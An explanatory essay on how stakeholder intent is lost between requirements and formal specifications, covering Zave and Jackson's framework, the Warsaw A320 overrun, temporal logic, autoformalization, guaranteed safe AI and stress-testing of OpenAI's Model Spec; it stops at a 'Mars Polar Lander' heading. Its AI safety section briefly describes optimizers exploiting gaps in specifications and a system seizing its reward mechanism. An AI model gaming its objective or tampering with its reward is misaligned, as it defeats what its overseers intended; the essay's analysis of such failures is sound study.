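# How stakeholder intent is lost on the way to a formal specification, and what language models change

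## What lies between a stakeholder's intent and a formal specification

A formal specification states what a system must do, in a language with exact mathematical meaning. That exactness lets a computer check a design or program against the specification and, if the check succeeds, produce a proof that the system meets it in every case the specification covers. Engineers use such proofs for railway signalling, avionics, processors and cryptographic software. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, also depends on them. But the proof relates only two formal objects, the system and the specification. If the specification omits something people need, or rests on a false belief about the world, the system can satisfy it and still do something nobody wanted.

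A system's stakeholders are anyone whose needs it should serve or whose safety it affects. An aircraft's passengers are stakeholders as much as the airline that buys it. Stakeholders' intent is what they want to be true of the world, including what they have not said or not yet considered. Several steps lie between that intent and a running system, and part of the intent can be lost at each step.

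The first step is elicitation, in which analysts collect statements of what stakeholders need through interviews, observation, workshops or existing documents. People tend to leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Easterbrook (2004) observes in *What are requirements?* that stakeholders often respond to questions about their needs by describing how they think the new system should work. For example, a building manager asked about security may request passwords when the need is to keep strangers out.

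The analyst then turns these statements into written requirements. Later readers see the requirements without the conversation behind them, and the wording may allow more than one reading. Someone then translates the prose into a formal specification. The formal language requires the translator to settle every point the prose left open, and they may do so without noticing. They may also write a formula that doesn't mean what they think it means. Finally, programmers build the system. Mistakes happen here too, but this is the only step whose result a machine can check against its starting point, the formal specification.

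### Requirements, domain assumptions and specifications

The standard account of the gap between wishes and specifications comes from the computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who developed it in a series of papers in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they began because they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic issues better. Their framework reached its mature form in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), and "A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications" (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000) condensed it.

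The framework distinguishes the machine, which is the computer and software that engineers will build, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will observe and judge the machine's effects. The two interact only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift, whose controller shares the motor switch and floor sensors with the environment, but not the position of the car or the departure of a passenger who has given up waiting.

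Three kinds of statement follow from this division. A requirement describes what should be true in the world once the system is in use. A domain assumption describes how the world behaves regardless of the system. A specification describes what the system must do at its boundary with the world, in terms of shared phenomena only. Requirements and domain assumptions differ in grammatical mood. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page, reproduces definitions from the 1997 paper in which requirements and specifications are "optative", expressing a wish, while domain assumptions are "indicative", expressing a supposed fact.

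What ties them together is a condition that engineers usually write as

D, S ⊢ R

where D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. (Jackson himself writes E, for environment, in place of D.) The symbol ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows by logic from the left-hand side. If the world behaves as D describes, and someone installs a machine that satisfies S, then R will come true. Jackson insists that this is an entailment and not merely a true "if … then" sentence about the world, because R has to follow from D and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Anything else that the argument needs must appear in D, where somebody can question it. van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, adds that the assumptions and the specification must be consistent with one another. The addition matters, since any conclusion whatever follows from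 a contradiction.

Jackson's lift illustrates the condition. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor. The controller cannot detect the car's position directly, so the specification relies on two facts about the equipment. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification is therefore to run the motor upwards, wait for the sensor to come on, and switch the motor off. The car halts 8.25 − 8 = 0.25 inches below the floor, which is close enough. If a worn brake lets the car travel 10 inches instead, it halts 1.75 inches above the floor and a passenger may trip, even though the controller has met the specification.

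Some requirements cannot be turned into a specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This requirement is easy to formalize, but conventional lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no software could satisfy it.

The lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) list three repairs for when the argument from D and S to R fails: strengthen the specification (S), strengthen the domain assumptions (D), or weaken the requirement (R). Their example is a level crossing. The gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing, and the specification is to lower it when an approaching train is 200 metres away. The proof assumes that the gate takes 10 seconds to come down and that trains travel slower than 72 kilometres an hour, so that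 they need more than 10 seconds to cover the 200 metres. An engineer who doubts the speed assumption could start lowering the gate earlier, which strengthens S, or ask the railway for a speed limit, which gives some support for D. Writing the assumption down also completes the proof, but it doesn't make the crossing safer if trains go faster than that.

Some assumptions are more reliable than others. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes properties that hold by natural law, hypotheses that usually hold, and expectations about how people will behave, which a machine cannot enforce. His example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the driver wants to start. The controller can't detect what the driver wants, so it relies on engine speed, because the engine speeds up when the driver presses the accelerator, and the driver presses the accelerator when she wants to go. But the engine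 also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the handbrake could release when the driver doesn't want to move, even if the controller's code is correct.

### The reverse-thrust example

The best-known illustration of the condition concerns aircraft. After touchdown an airliner slows down partly by reversing the thrust of its engines. In flight the same action is extremely dangerous, so software keeps reverse thrust locked until the aircraft is on the ground. In the textbook version, which Easterbrook credits to Jackson, the statements are these:

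- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel pulses are on.
- D1: the wheel pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The software cannot directly detect whether the aircraft is moving on the runway. It receives only the pulses that sensors send while the wheels turn. S links reverse thrust to pulses, D1 links pulses to turning wheels, and D2 links turning wheels to movement on the runway. Together they entail R, which links reverse thrust to movement on the runway.

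But D2 is not always true. On a wet runway, an aircraft can aquaplane, with its tyres riding on a film of water without turning. The table shows how the statements apply in four situations.

| Situation | On runway | Wheels turning | Pulses on | Reverse thrust available | S | D1 | D2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry landing | yes | yes | yes | yes | true | true | true | true |
| Normal flight | no | no | no | no | true | true | true | true |
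| Aquaplaning | yes | no | no | no | true | true | false | false |
| Wheels spinning in flight | no | yes | yes | yes | true | true | false | false |

S is true in every row, so a tester who compared the software with its specification would find no fault, and a formal proof of its correctness would be sound. But the requirement fails in the aquaplaning row, because the pilot has no reverse thrust when he needs it. In the last row, the wheels are turning during flight, which Easterbrook attributes, not quite seriously, to mice that stow away in the wheel bay and use the wheels for exercise. The danger there is that reverse thrust is available in the air.

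Teachers usually link the example to a real accident, the overrun of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Godfrey and colleagues use an overrun of this kind as their real-world case and attribute it to wheels that were hydroplaning instead of turning. Van Lamsweerde writes more cautiously that the accident "might have resulted" from the false assumption about wheels. The official account, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), differs from the textbooks on the central detail. The A320's thrust reversers deployed only when the shock absorbers at both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, and they did not depend on wheel signals. The ground spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy lift, extended either on the same compression signal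 or when the wheels of both main gears turned faster than the equivalent of 72 knots. The wheel brakes in their normal mode also needed turning wheels.

The aircraft came in fast, in heavy rain, with a strong tailwind and one wing low. Its right main gear touched the runway 770 metres past the threshold. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only when the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The remaining 1,275 metres were too short for stopping on a flooded surface. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on, killing one crew member and one passenger. At the deceleration it achieved, it needed roughly another 310 metres of runway to stop, less than half the 755 metres it had covered between the two touchdowns.

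Figures in Leyman's *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) show why the shock absorbers stayed extended. He estimates that when the nose wheel came down, at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes and the wheels only 9.3. So the false assumption at Warsaw was that an aircraft on the runway has its weight on both main gears. The textbook argument keeps its structure, but with a different sensor. Leyman writes that wheel speed could also have triggered the reversers, but the official description of the system rules this out, and he says he does not wish to dispute the official findings.

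The first assumption depended on a second, that pilots would not approach too fast. In van Lamsweerde's terms, this assumption about people was an expectation. According to Leyman, the logic would work at approach speeds up to 23 knots above normal. Airbus's manual let pilots add up to 15 knots when they feared windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots, but Lufthansa's let them add 20, which left only 3. The crew ended up 29 knots above normal.

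The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributed the crash to the crew's decisions, above all the decision to land with an excessive tailwind when they could still have gone around. It treated the specified braking logic as a limit on what the crew could do afterwards, not as the cause. Leyman's calculations support the view that both mattered. Changing only the logic would have cut the stopping distance from about 3,160 metres to 2,745, just inside the length of the runway, while removing only the excess airspeed would have cut it to 2,700. The investigators also asked the manufacturer to consider an emergency override, because the pilots had no way to unlock the spoilers or the reversers themselves.

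### Specifications that are too weak or too strong

The aquaplaning and spinning-wheels rows of the table show opposite failures, which can be defined precisely using two sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of what happens at the system's boundary and in the world around it. Let I be the set of behaviours that stakeholders intend or would accept, and P the set that the specification permits. A specification is too weak if P includes a behaviour outside I, and too strong if P leaves out a behaviour in I. The wheel-pulse specification has both faults because it permits reverse thrust in flight when the wheels are spinning and forbids it on a flooded runway.

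The two faults show up differently. If B is the set of behaviours that the finished system can produce, a correctness proof establishes that B lies inside P. Where P is too weak, the system may produce unwanted behaviour even though the proof holds, and the verification will not reveal it. Where P is too strong, engineers sometimes notice because the proof fails for a design they know to be good. They do not notice if they built the system to the same specification. The Warsaw logic, for example, worked as its designers had specified.

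Many research papers use "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but they differ on which is which. Some authors call a specification sound when every correct program satisfies it, so it is not too strong. Others call it sound when every program that satisfies it is correct, so it is not too weak. Each group uses "complete" for the other property. A figure for "soundness" in one paper may therefore measure what another paper reports as "completeness", and the only way to tell is to check the definitions in each.

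### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation is checking that the specification matches what stakeholders meant. Easterbrook splits each into two questions. The verification questions are whether the program satisfies its specification, and whether the specification satisfies the stated requirements given the stated domain assumptions, which is Zave and Jackson's condition again. The validation questions are whether the analysts discovered and understood all the relevant requirements, and whether they did the same for all the relevant facts about the domain.

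Both verification questions have objective answers once all the statements are precise enough, and software could in principle answer them. Easterbrook adds that engineers usually check the second by hand, if at all, because precise requirements and assumptions take a lot of work to write. He considers validation inherently subjective, since two people can disagree about what the real requirements are or what is true of the world.

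That seems right for requirements but a little too sweeping for domain assumptions. Measurement can establish whether wheels turn on a flooded runway, regardless of what stakeholders think. But whether an aircraft should accept a slightly higher risk of reverse thrust in flight in exchange for more reliable braking on the ground depends on what stakeholders want, which no instrument can measure. A document can't settle the question either, because any document that claims to record what stakeholders want also needs validation. This chain of validation ends only when someone shows the specification, or its consequences, to the people concerned and they accept it or object.

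Even then, the answer may change. Easterbrook notes that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of new things she would like it to do. Stakeholders also differ, so the set I may not be the same for the airline as for its passengers, and somebody has to choose. Confusion between requirements and specifications makes all of this harder because, as *the engineering roles of requirements and specification* points out, it leaves people unsure what they should validate and against what.

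### Notation for formal specifications

Formal specifications use a few logical symbols: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if". Specifications of systems that run continuously, such as lifts and traffic lights, also need to describe order and time. One way to do this is linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats a behaviour as an endless sequence of steps and adds four main operators.

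"Always", which logicians write G (for "globally"), means that something holds now and at every later step. The formula G ¬(greenNorth ∧ greenEast) means that the two lights at a junction are never green together.

"Next", or X, refers to the following step. G (press → X lit) means that whenever someone presses the lift button, its lamp is lit one step later.

The operator F (for "finally"), read as "eventually", means now or at some later step. The formula G (press → F atFloor) means that after every press, the car eventually arrives.

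"Until", written U, joins two statements. The formula doorsClosed U atFloor means that the doors stay closed up to the moment the car reaches the floor, and that the car does eventually reach it. The everyday word "until" does not clearly imply that the car will arrive, and logicians have a separate operator, weak until, that does not require it to. Neither operator requires the doors to open once the car is there.

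Signal temporal logic (STL) extends the idea to continuous quantities and clock time. It can express conditions such as speed > 72 and put time limits on the operators. In one of Jackson's sample requirements, a lift standing at a floor must start opening its doors within half a second after someone inside presses the door-open button. In STL this becomes G ((press ∧ stationary) → F[0, 0.5] opening). Jackson holds that a specification must be reducible to statements of two forms. One requires the machine to cause an event e within a time t whenever a condition c holds, and the other forbids it to let e happen while c holds. The corresponding STL formulas are G (c → F[0, t] e) and G (c → ¬e).

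Formulas that look alike can have very different meanings. Suppose a stakeholder wants the lift to come when someone calls it. G (press → F atFloor) is too weak, because a car that arrives a year later satisfies it. G (press → atFloor) is too strong, because it requires the car to be at the floor at the moment of the press. F (press → atFloor) is nearly worthless, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A single moment when nobody is pressing the button therefore satisfies the formula, even if the lift never moves.

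Programs that take an input, compute something and stop are usually specified with preconditions and postconditions. A precondition is what must hold before the program runs, and a postcondition is what must then hold when it finishes. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the precondition might be that the input is a finite list, and the postcondition that each item of the output is at least as large as the one before it. This postcondition is too weak, because a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. The usual fix is to also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Like domain assumptions, preconditions limit the proof to runs in which they hold, so a caller who violates one has no guarantee about the result.

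### Autoformalization

Writing such formulas by hand takes specialists a long time, and much recent research tries to automate it. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines autoformalization as transforming informal mathematical propositions into formal representations that a computer can verify. The need was most obvious in mathematics, where the paper reports that formalizing the four colour theorem took nearly five years and Kepler's conjecture more than ten. Weng, Du and colleagues see the same principle in software, where the input is a description of what a program should do and the output is a logical formula or a set of checkable conditions on the code. For requirements, then, autoformalization means automatically translating natural-language requirements into a formal language, nowadays with a large language model.

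Weng and colleagues make two observations that apply directly here. First, a proof assistant may accept a formal statement even if the translation is wrong, just as F (press → atFloor) is well-formed LTL but does not capture the requirement. Second, a formal statement always contains enough information to recover the informal one, but the reverse does not always hold. Whoever formalizes a vague sentence therefore has to add something to it. Experiments are needed to determine how often language models add the wrong thing, but even a better translator would have to add something.

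### Five patterns of loss

Engineers have long sorted requirements failures by origin. *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of lecture slides, distinguishes between misunderstanding or misexpressing a situation and leaving it out of the requirements. Jackson divides the failures more finely, into requirements that nobody correctly identified, those expressed obscurely or imprecisely, and those based on faulty reasoning about the environment. Formal languages introduce another source of error, and when it is included, the losses fall into five patterns.

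An elicitation error occurs when the record of what stakeholders need is wrong, even if it is perfectly clear. For example, the building manager needed to keep strangers out, but the file contains a demand for passwords.

A missing requirement is something stakeholders need that no document states. The level-crossing requirement covers trains and gates but not cars. Godfrey and colleagues ask whether a driver already on the tracks has time to clear them, and whether the descending gate will get in the way. Proving that the gate is always down in time would not settle either question.

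A requirement is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings. The ambiguity often comes from ordinary nouns. Airline staff talk about "flights" without difficulty, but Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is a flight, and whether one flight can consist of two legs on different planes. His remedy is the designation, an explicit rule for recognising what a formal term refers to in the world. Even "mother" needs one, since some readers may include stepmothers and adoptive mothers and others may not.

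A false domain assumption is an untrue statement about the world that the specification relies on. The requirement may still be right, the wording clear and the logic valid, as in the reverse-thrust example. An assumption can also be true in one place and false in another. Easterbrook's password system might work well in an office and fail completely in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

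A translation error occurs when a written requirement has one reasonable reading and the formula means something else. Examples include writing F (press → atFloor) instead of G (press → F atFloor), and writing a postcondition for sorting that an empty list can satisfy.

Some real cases fit more than one heading. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut while it was open. The indicator followed the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson blames the lack of an explicit designation for "valve shut", which makes this a case of ambiguity. One could equally say that the designers wrongly assumed the valve would always follow the current. Which description fits better depends on what the designers had written down and what they believed when they wrote it.

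Two conventions keep the counts of different studies roughly comparable. If the written requirement already covers the situation that went wrong, the fault belongs to the domain assumptions, not to a missing requirement. For example, "moving on the runway" includes wet runways, so rain needs no separate requirement. If a sentence has two reasonable readings and the formula faithfully renders the one the stakeholder did not mean, the fault is ambiguity, not a mistake in logic, because a more accurate translator could have produced the same formula.

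## Why AI safety proposals depend on the specification

At Warsaw, an unusual landing exposed a weakness in the braking logic's specification by chance. In many AI systems, by contrast, a training process or planning algorithm searches through many possible behaviours and keeps those that score best on a stated objective. If a behaviour nobody intended scores well, the search tends to find it. AI safety researchers call a system misaligned when it acts against people's intentions. A specification that has lost part of the intent can cause misalignment even if training works perfectly and every proof is valid.

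### Optimization and weak specifications

Suppose an engineer wants a lift controller that minimizes the average time between a button press and the car's arrival, but forgets to specify that the doors must stay open while people get in. Closing the doors on slow passengers saves a second or two at each stop. A programmer writing the controller by hand would probably never think of this, but an automatic search may well find it because it improves the score. Requirements that people forget to state often take time or other resources to meet, so violating them often improves the score.

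A stronger search can make unintended behaviour more likely even when the specification stays the same. Suppose that one in a thousand of the permitted behaviours is unintended, and that the unintended ones score higher than all the rest. A system that picks a permitted behaviour at random does something unintended 0.1% of the time. If it draws 100 at random and keeps the highest-scoring one, the figure is about 10%. With 1,000 draws it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.9%. In general the probability is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the unintended share and n is the number of draws. This result depends on the assumption about scores. If unintended behaviours score no better than others, a stronger search does not make them more likely.

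Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measurable stand-in for harm may agree with people's judgement in ordinary situations but stop agreeing once a system optimizes for it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if a strong optimizer must meet it. They also require safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, rather than ones it could always satisfy a little better, because this reduces the pressure to optimize. This helps, but an inaccurate specification can still permit unintended behaviours, and a separate objective such as speed or profit may favour them.

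Two stories often illustrate the danger. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, read both as requirements that somebody failed to state precisely enough. The paperclip order is too weak because it permits the catastrophe without asking for it, whereas Midas's wish requires his food to turn to gold.

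### Systems that do not pursue their specification

Misalignment can also arise when the specification is right. Dalrymple and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which a system fails to internalize its goals in the intended way. For example, a warehouse robot might be trained to stop for people. If everyone in the training runs wears an orange vest, the robot may learn to stop for vests instead. Rewriting the requirement would not help, because "stop for people" was already correct. Kaindl and Ferdigg likewise concede that their own field has this limit, because even a perfect specification would not help against a malevolent superintelligence, which need not satisfy it.

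The boundary between the two problems depends on what counts as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a system that maximizes a reward signal from human feedback by taking control of the reward mechanism. If the specification is "maximize the signal", the system has met it and the specification is at fault. If the specification is "do what these people want", the system has not met it.

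In principle, checking a system against its specification exposes the robot's fault but not the lift's. A verifier would find a case in which the robot hits somebody without a vest, so the proof would fail, but the lift controller would pass. Proposals to verify AI systems therefore address only the failure to pursue a specification. Everything else depends on the specification and the assumptions behind it.

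### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call a family of such proposals "guaranteed safe AI." Each proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The guarantee holds regardless of how engineers built the system, even if nobody can interpret its inner workings.

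The structure is close to Zave and Jackson's condition, D, S ⊢ R. The world model takes the place of the domain assumptions, D, and the AI system's behaviour takes the place of the specification, S. Despite its name, the safety specification corresponds to the requirement, R, because it describes outcomes in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give much the same reason as Jackson for including a world model. Without one, a verifier can check only how outputs depend on inputs, but people usually care about outcomes. A world model can also be wrong about the world, just as the domain assumptions in the reverse-thrust example were wrong about wet runways.

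Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The system then satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 92% after a day and about 7% after 30 days. No readable model predicts human behaviour accurately, so they suggest specifying a set of things each person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. They would also monitor the world model while the system runs and switch to a trustworthy backup if its predictions fail.

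They list eight levels of safety specification, ordered by how much safety each would give if people implemented it successfully. The right-hand column of the table applies the patterns of loss from the previous section.

| Level | Form of the safety specification | Where intent can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Everywhere |
| 1 | Human judges rely on intuition and preference | Cases the judges misjudge or never see |
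| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | Ambiguity, which the interpreter resolves |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties | Everything outside those properties |
| 4 | Logic, with neural networks linking its terms to the world | What the networks have learned a term to mean |
| 5 | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | Errors and omissions the auditors overlook |
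| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties | Omissions and translation errors in a very large text |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Nowhere, by definition |

If successfully implemented, a level 6 specification would give more safety than one at level 3, but its writers would also have far more chances to get something wrong. Level 7 is the set of intended behaviours written out in full, which every other level is meant to approximate.

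### "Harm" and other vague terms

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such specifications are hard to write. For example, if a chatbot must never give harmful advice, the specification needs a very detailed world model, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would avoid this, but would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of "harm". Lying and obeying instructions raise similar difficulties. Learning the specification from human behaviour does not remove these difficulties, since most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences equally well, however much data there is.

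Their first remedy is to start with narrow properties, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens, or that an AI chip works only in a permitted location. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, likewise call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. That specification is easy to write, but it allows a thief to log in with a stolen password, which the owner wanted to prevent. Similarly, a synthesizer that provably cannot make the pathogens on a list may still make one that is missing from the list. Such guarantees are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for guarantees of the broader property.

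Another remedy is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can formally define a collision, for example, although nobody can formally define what it means for a car's camera software to recognize a pedestrian correctly. This makes the requirement simpler, but the proof still needs an assumption about how often the software misses a pedestrian, so part of the difficulty moves into the world model.

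The third remedy is to have AI systems write parts of the specification and have people audit those parts. AI systems could also criticize drafts, or generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. Generating cases seems the most promising, because a stakeholder can judge a concrete case without reading any logic. This method cannot reveal a need that both candidates omit, unless a case happens to remind somebody of it.

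*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes examples whose specifications are prose requirements that nobody has yet formalized. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the one for a climate-management system is to ensure the stability of the climate and the health of the ecosystem. Another example would replace old software with verified code by inferring the software's intended function from the code itself. The old code may contain bugs, so this inference could formalize a bug as intended behavior. Under the proposal, however, stakeholders would also help to craft the specification interactively.

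### Criticisms and replies

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects to what he sees as overclaiming about formal verification, though he wants it used alongside other approaches. He calls neural network weights intractable to reason about, since even a small model of a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. Tegmark and Omohundro had already proposed a way around this. They expect neural networks to discover algorithms, which AI would then turn into conventional code with a proof attached, and only the code would run. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code would match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, people would keep using neural networks for those tasks, and someone would still have to deal with the risks.

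His other main objection applies to the specification directly. He argues that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier only move the problem, because somebody must now show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They write that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Both sides seem right. The problem does move, but moving it is useful if the assumptions become easier to inspect. They probably do for a model of a braking system, but this is much less clear for a learned model of human society.

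The difficulty is clearest in physical systems. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered faults in the software, but not a defective transistor in the computer or the landing itself. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that whatever follows from a given set of axioms has a formal proof, but it does not establish which axioms are true of Mars. It therefore does not support the inference, made by some defenders of provable safety, that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof.

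DNA synthesis is the most disputed example. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety, and design software that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds says this asks for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. His criticism is fair for the broad version, but it does not apply to a machine that provably refuses to make certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues propose such a machine, but they also propose a screening system that should reject any sequence usable in producing pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, which brings back the problem of defining harm.

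Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing verified code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hard ones. They wanted humans to control the specification, with AI helping to ensure that it covers every desirable property. AI systems have since become much better at writing code and proofs, so more of the difficulty now lies in the specification. AI's help with the specification is also harder to check than its code or proofs, because no proof can show that a list of desirable properties is complete.

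### Written principles and judgment

A rival approach accepts that the specification will be incomplete and relies on the model to interpret it sensibly. Developers write principles in ordinary language and train the model to apply them, which corresponds to level 2 in the table. One example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. It is prose and has no exact mathematical meaning, although OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework".

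In October 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the Model Spec on five values. The company calls the first, faithfulness to what people intend, the foundation. The others are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new text also covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. A conventional formal specification permits whatever it does not forbid, whereas under the Model Spec the model is supposed to notice what is missing and supply it.

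The Model Spec, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against two opposite failings. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users did not anticipate, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The Spec recommends that the model raise the overlooked consequence and leave the decision to the user, for example by suggesting that the user reconsider an angry email. In engineering terms, this is validation at the moment of use, with the stakeholder present. It does less for people who are affected by the action but are not in the conversation.

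Mowshowitz considers many of the new examples too easy because their answers are so clear that they teach the model little about hard cases. He also points to a rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation. He asks why the rule mentions only side effects, since a sensible reader will assume that it covers all effects but a literal reader could find it too weak.

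Researchers can test how consistently models interpret such a document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored how far each answer favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

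The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the version of the Model Spec in force at the time. Three models from different companies judged the answers, and an answer failed if most of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another. When very different answers all fail, the Model Spec may contain a contradiction that leaves no acceptable answer. The researchers read such cases and found direct conflicts between principles. In other cases, very different answers all passed, which suggests that the Model Spec is too weak to separate good answers from poor ones.

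The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so these percentages do not measure how often problems arise in ordinary use. The judges' disagreement is more informative. Each pair agreed on only about 70% of verdicts, and Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. Two correct checkers cannot disagree about whether a given behaviour complies with a formal specification, but whoever interprets a prose specification decides part of what it means. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes the same discretion in training, where human annotators and training algorithms must choose between conflicting or vague principles when they rank a model's answers.

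A prose specification also doesn't ensure that the model follows it. In OpenAI's tests of text-only conversations, compliance for its later GPT-5 models clustered in the mid-to-high 80s. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company again acknowledged, with the October revision, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Low compliance could come from the model or from the text, and it is hard to tell which when judges agree only moderately.

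### Alignment as requirements engineering

Kaindl and Ferdigg argued in 2020 that AI safety had overlooked requirements engineering, the discipline that already studies such problems. They distinguish giving requirements to an existing superintelligence from working out what one should be like before it is built. For the first task they recommend formal logic to avoid ambiguity, but they note that someone must still say which objects in the world count as paperclips, and that requirements engineering has no general solution for incompleteness. They therefore prefer the second task, and planned to collect requirements from many kinds of stakeholders through online questionnaires. They expect existing methods to handle limits on what a superintelligence can do, but not the choice of its goals, which may require extending the theory.

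Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* starts from a more ordinary task, finding stop signs in images. Nobody can write a usable definition of every image that contains a stop sign, so Berry specifies the task by measures of success, acceptable values for them and the context of use. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign, and that a program returns 400 images, of which 190 contain one. Its recall, the share of the stop-sign images it finds, is 95%, and its precision, the share of its results that are right, is 47.5%. Whether these values are acceptable depends on the context. They may be good enough for people assembling training data, who can weed out the errors by checking 400 images instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car, the same program would cause constant needless braking, and cars behind might run into it.

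Berry applies Zave and Jackson's condition. R requires the system to return only images that contain stop signs, and to do this as well as a human would. S consists of the measures and their thresholds, and D of the facts about the world on which the argument depends, including that the training data are representative. Berry concludes that the truth of the whole formula is empirical, not logical. In Jackson's version, only the truth of D is empirical, and whether R follows from D and S is a matter of logic. With a specification made of averages, though, it also becomes uncertain whether R follows. Berry reasons that a car whose recall and precision match a human's will have no more accidents than a human driver. But the car could reach the same average while missing every sign with snow on it, whereas human drivers' mistakes might be scattered more or less at random, or fall mainly at quiet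 junctions, where they do less harm.

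## Accident investigations and anomaly records

Spaceflight offers unusually detailed evidence on how often intent gets lost on the way to a working system, because spacecraft projects write down requirements, log surprising behaviour during tests and in flight, and investigate losses at length. Accident investigators can trace a single requirement through several documents. Anomaly records contain less detail about each case, but researchers can count them.

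### Mars Polar Lander

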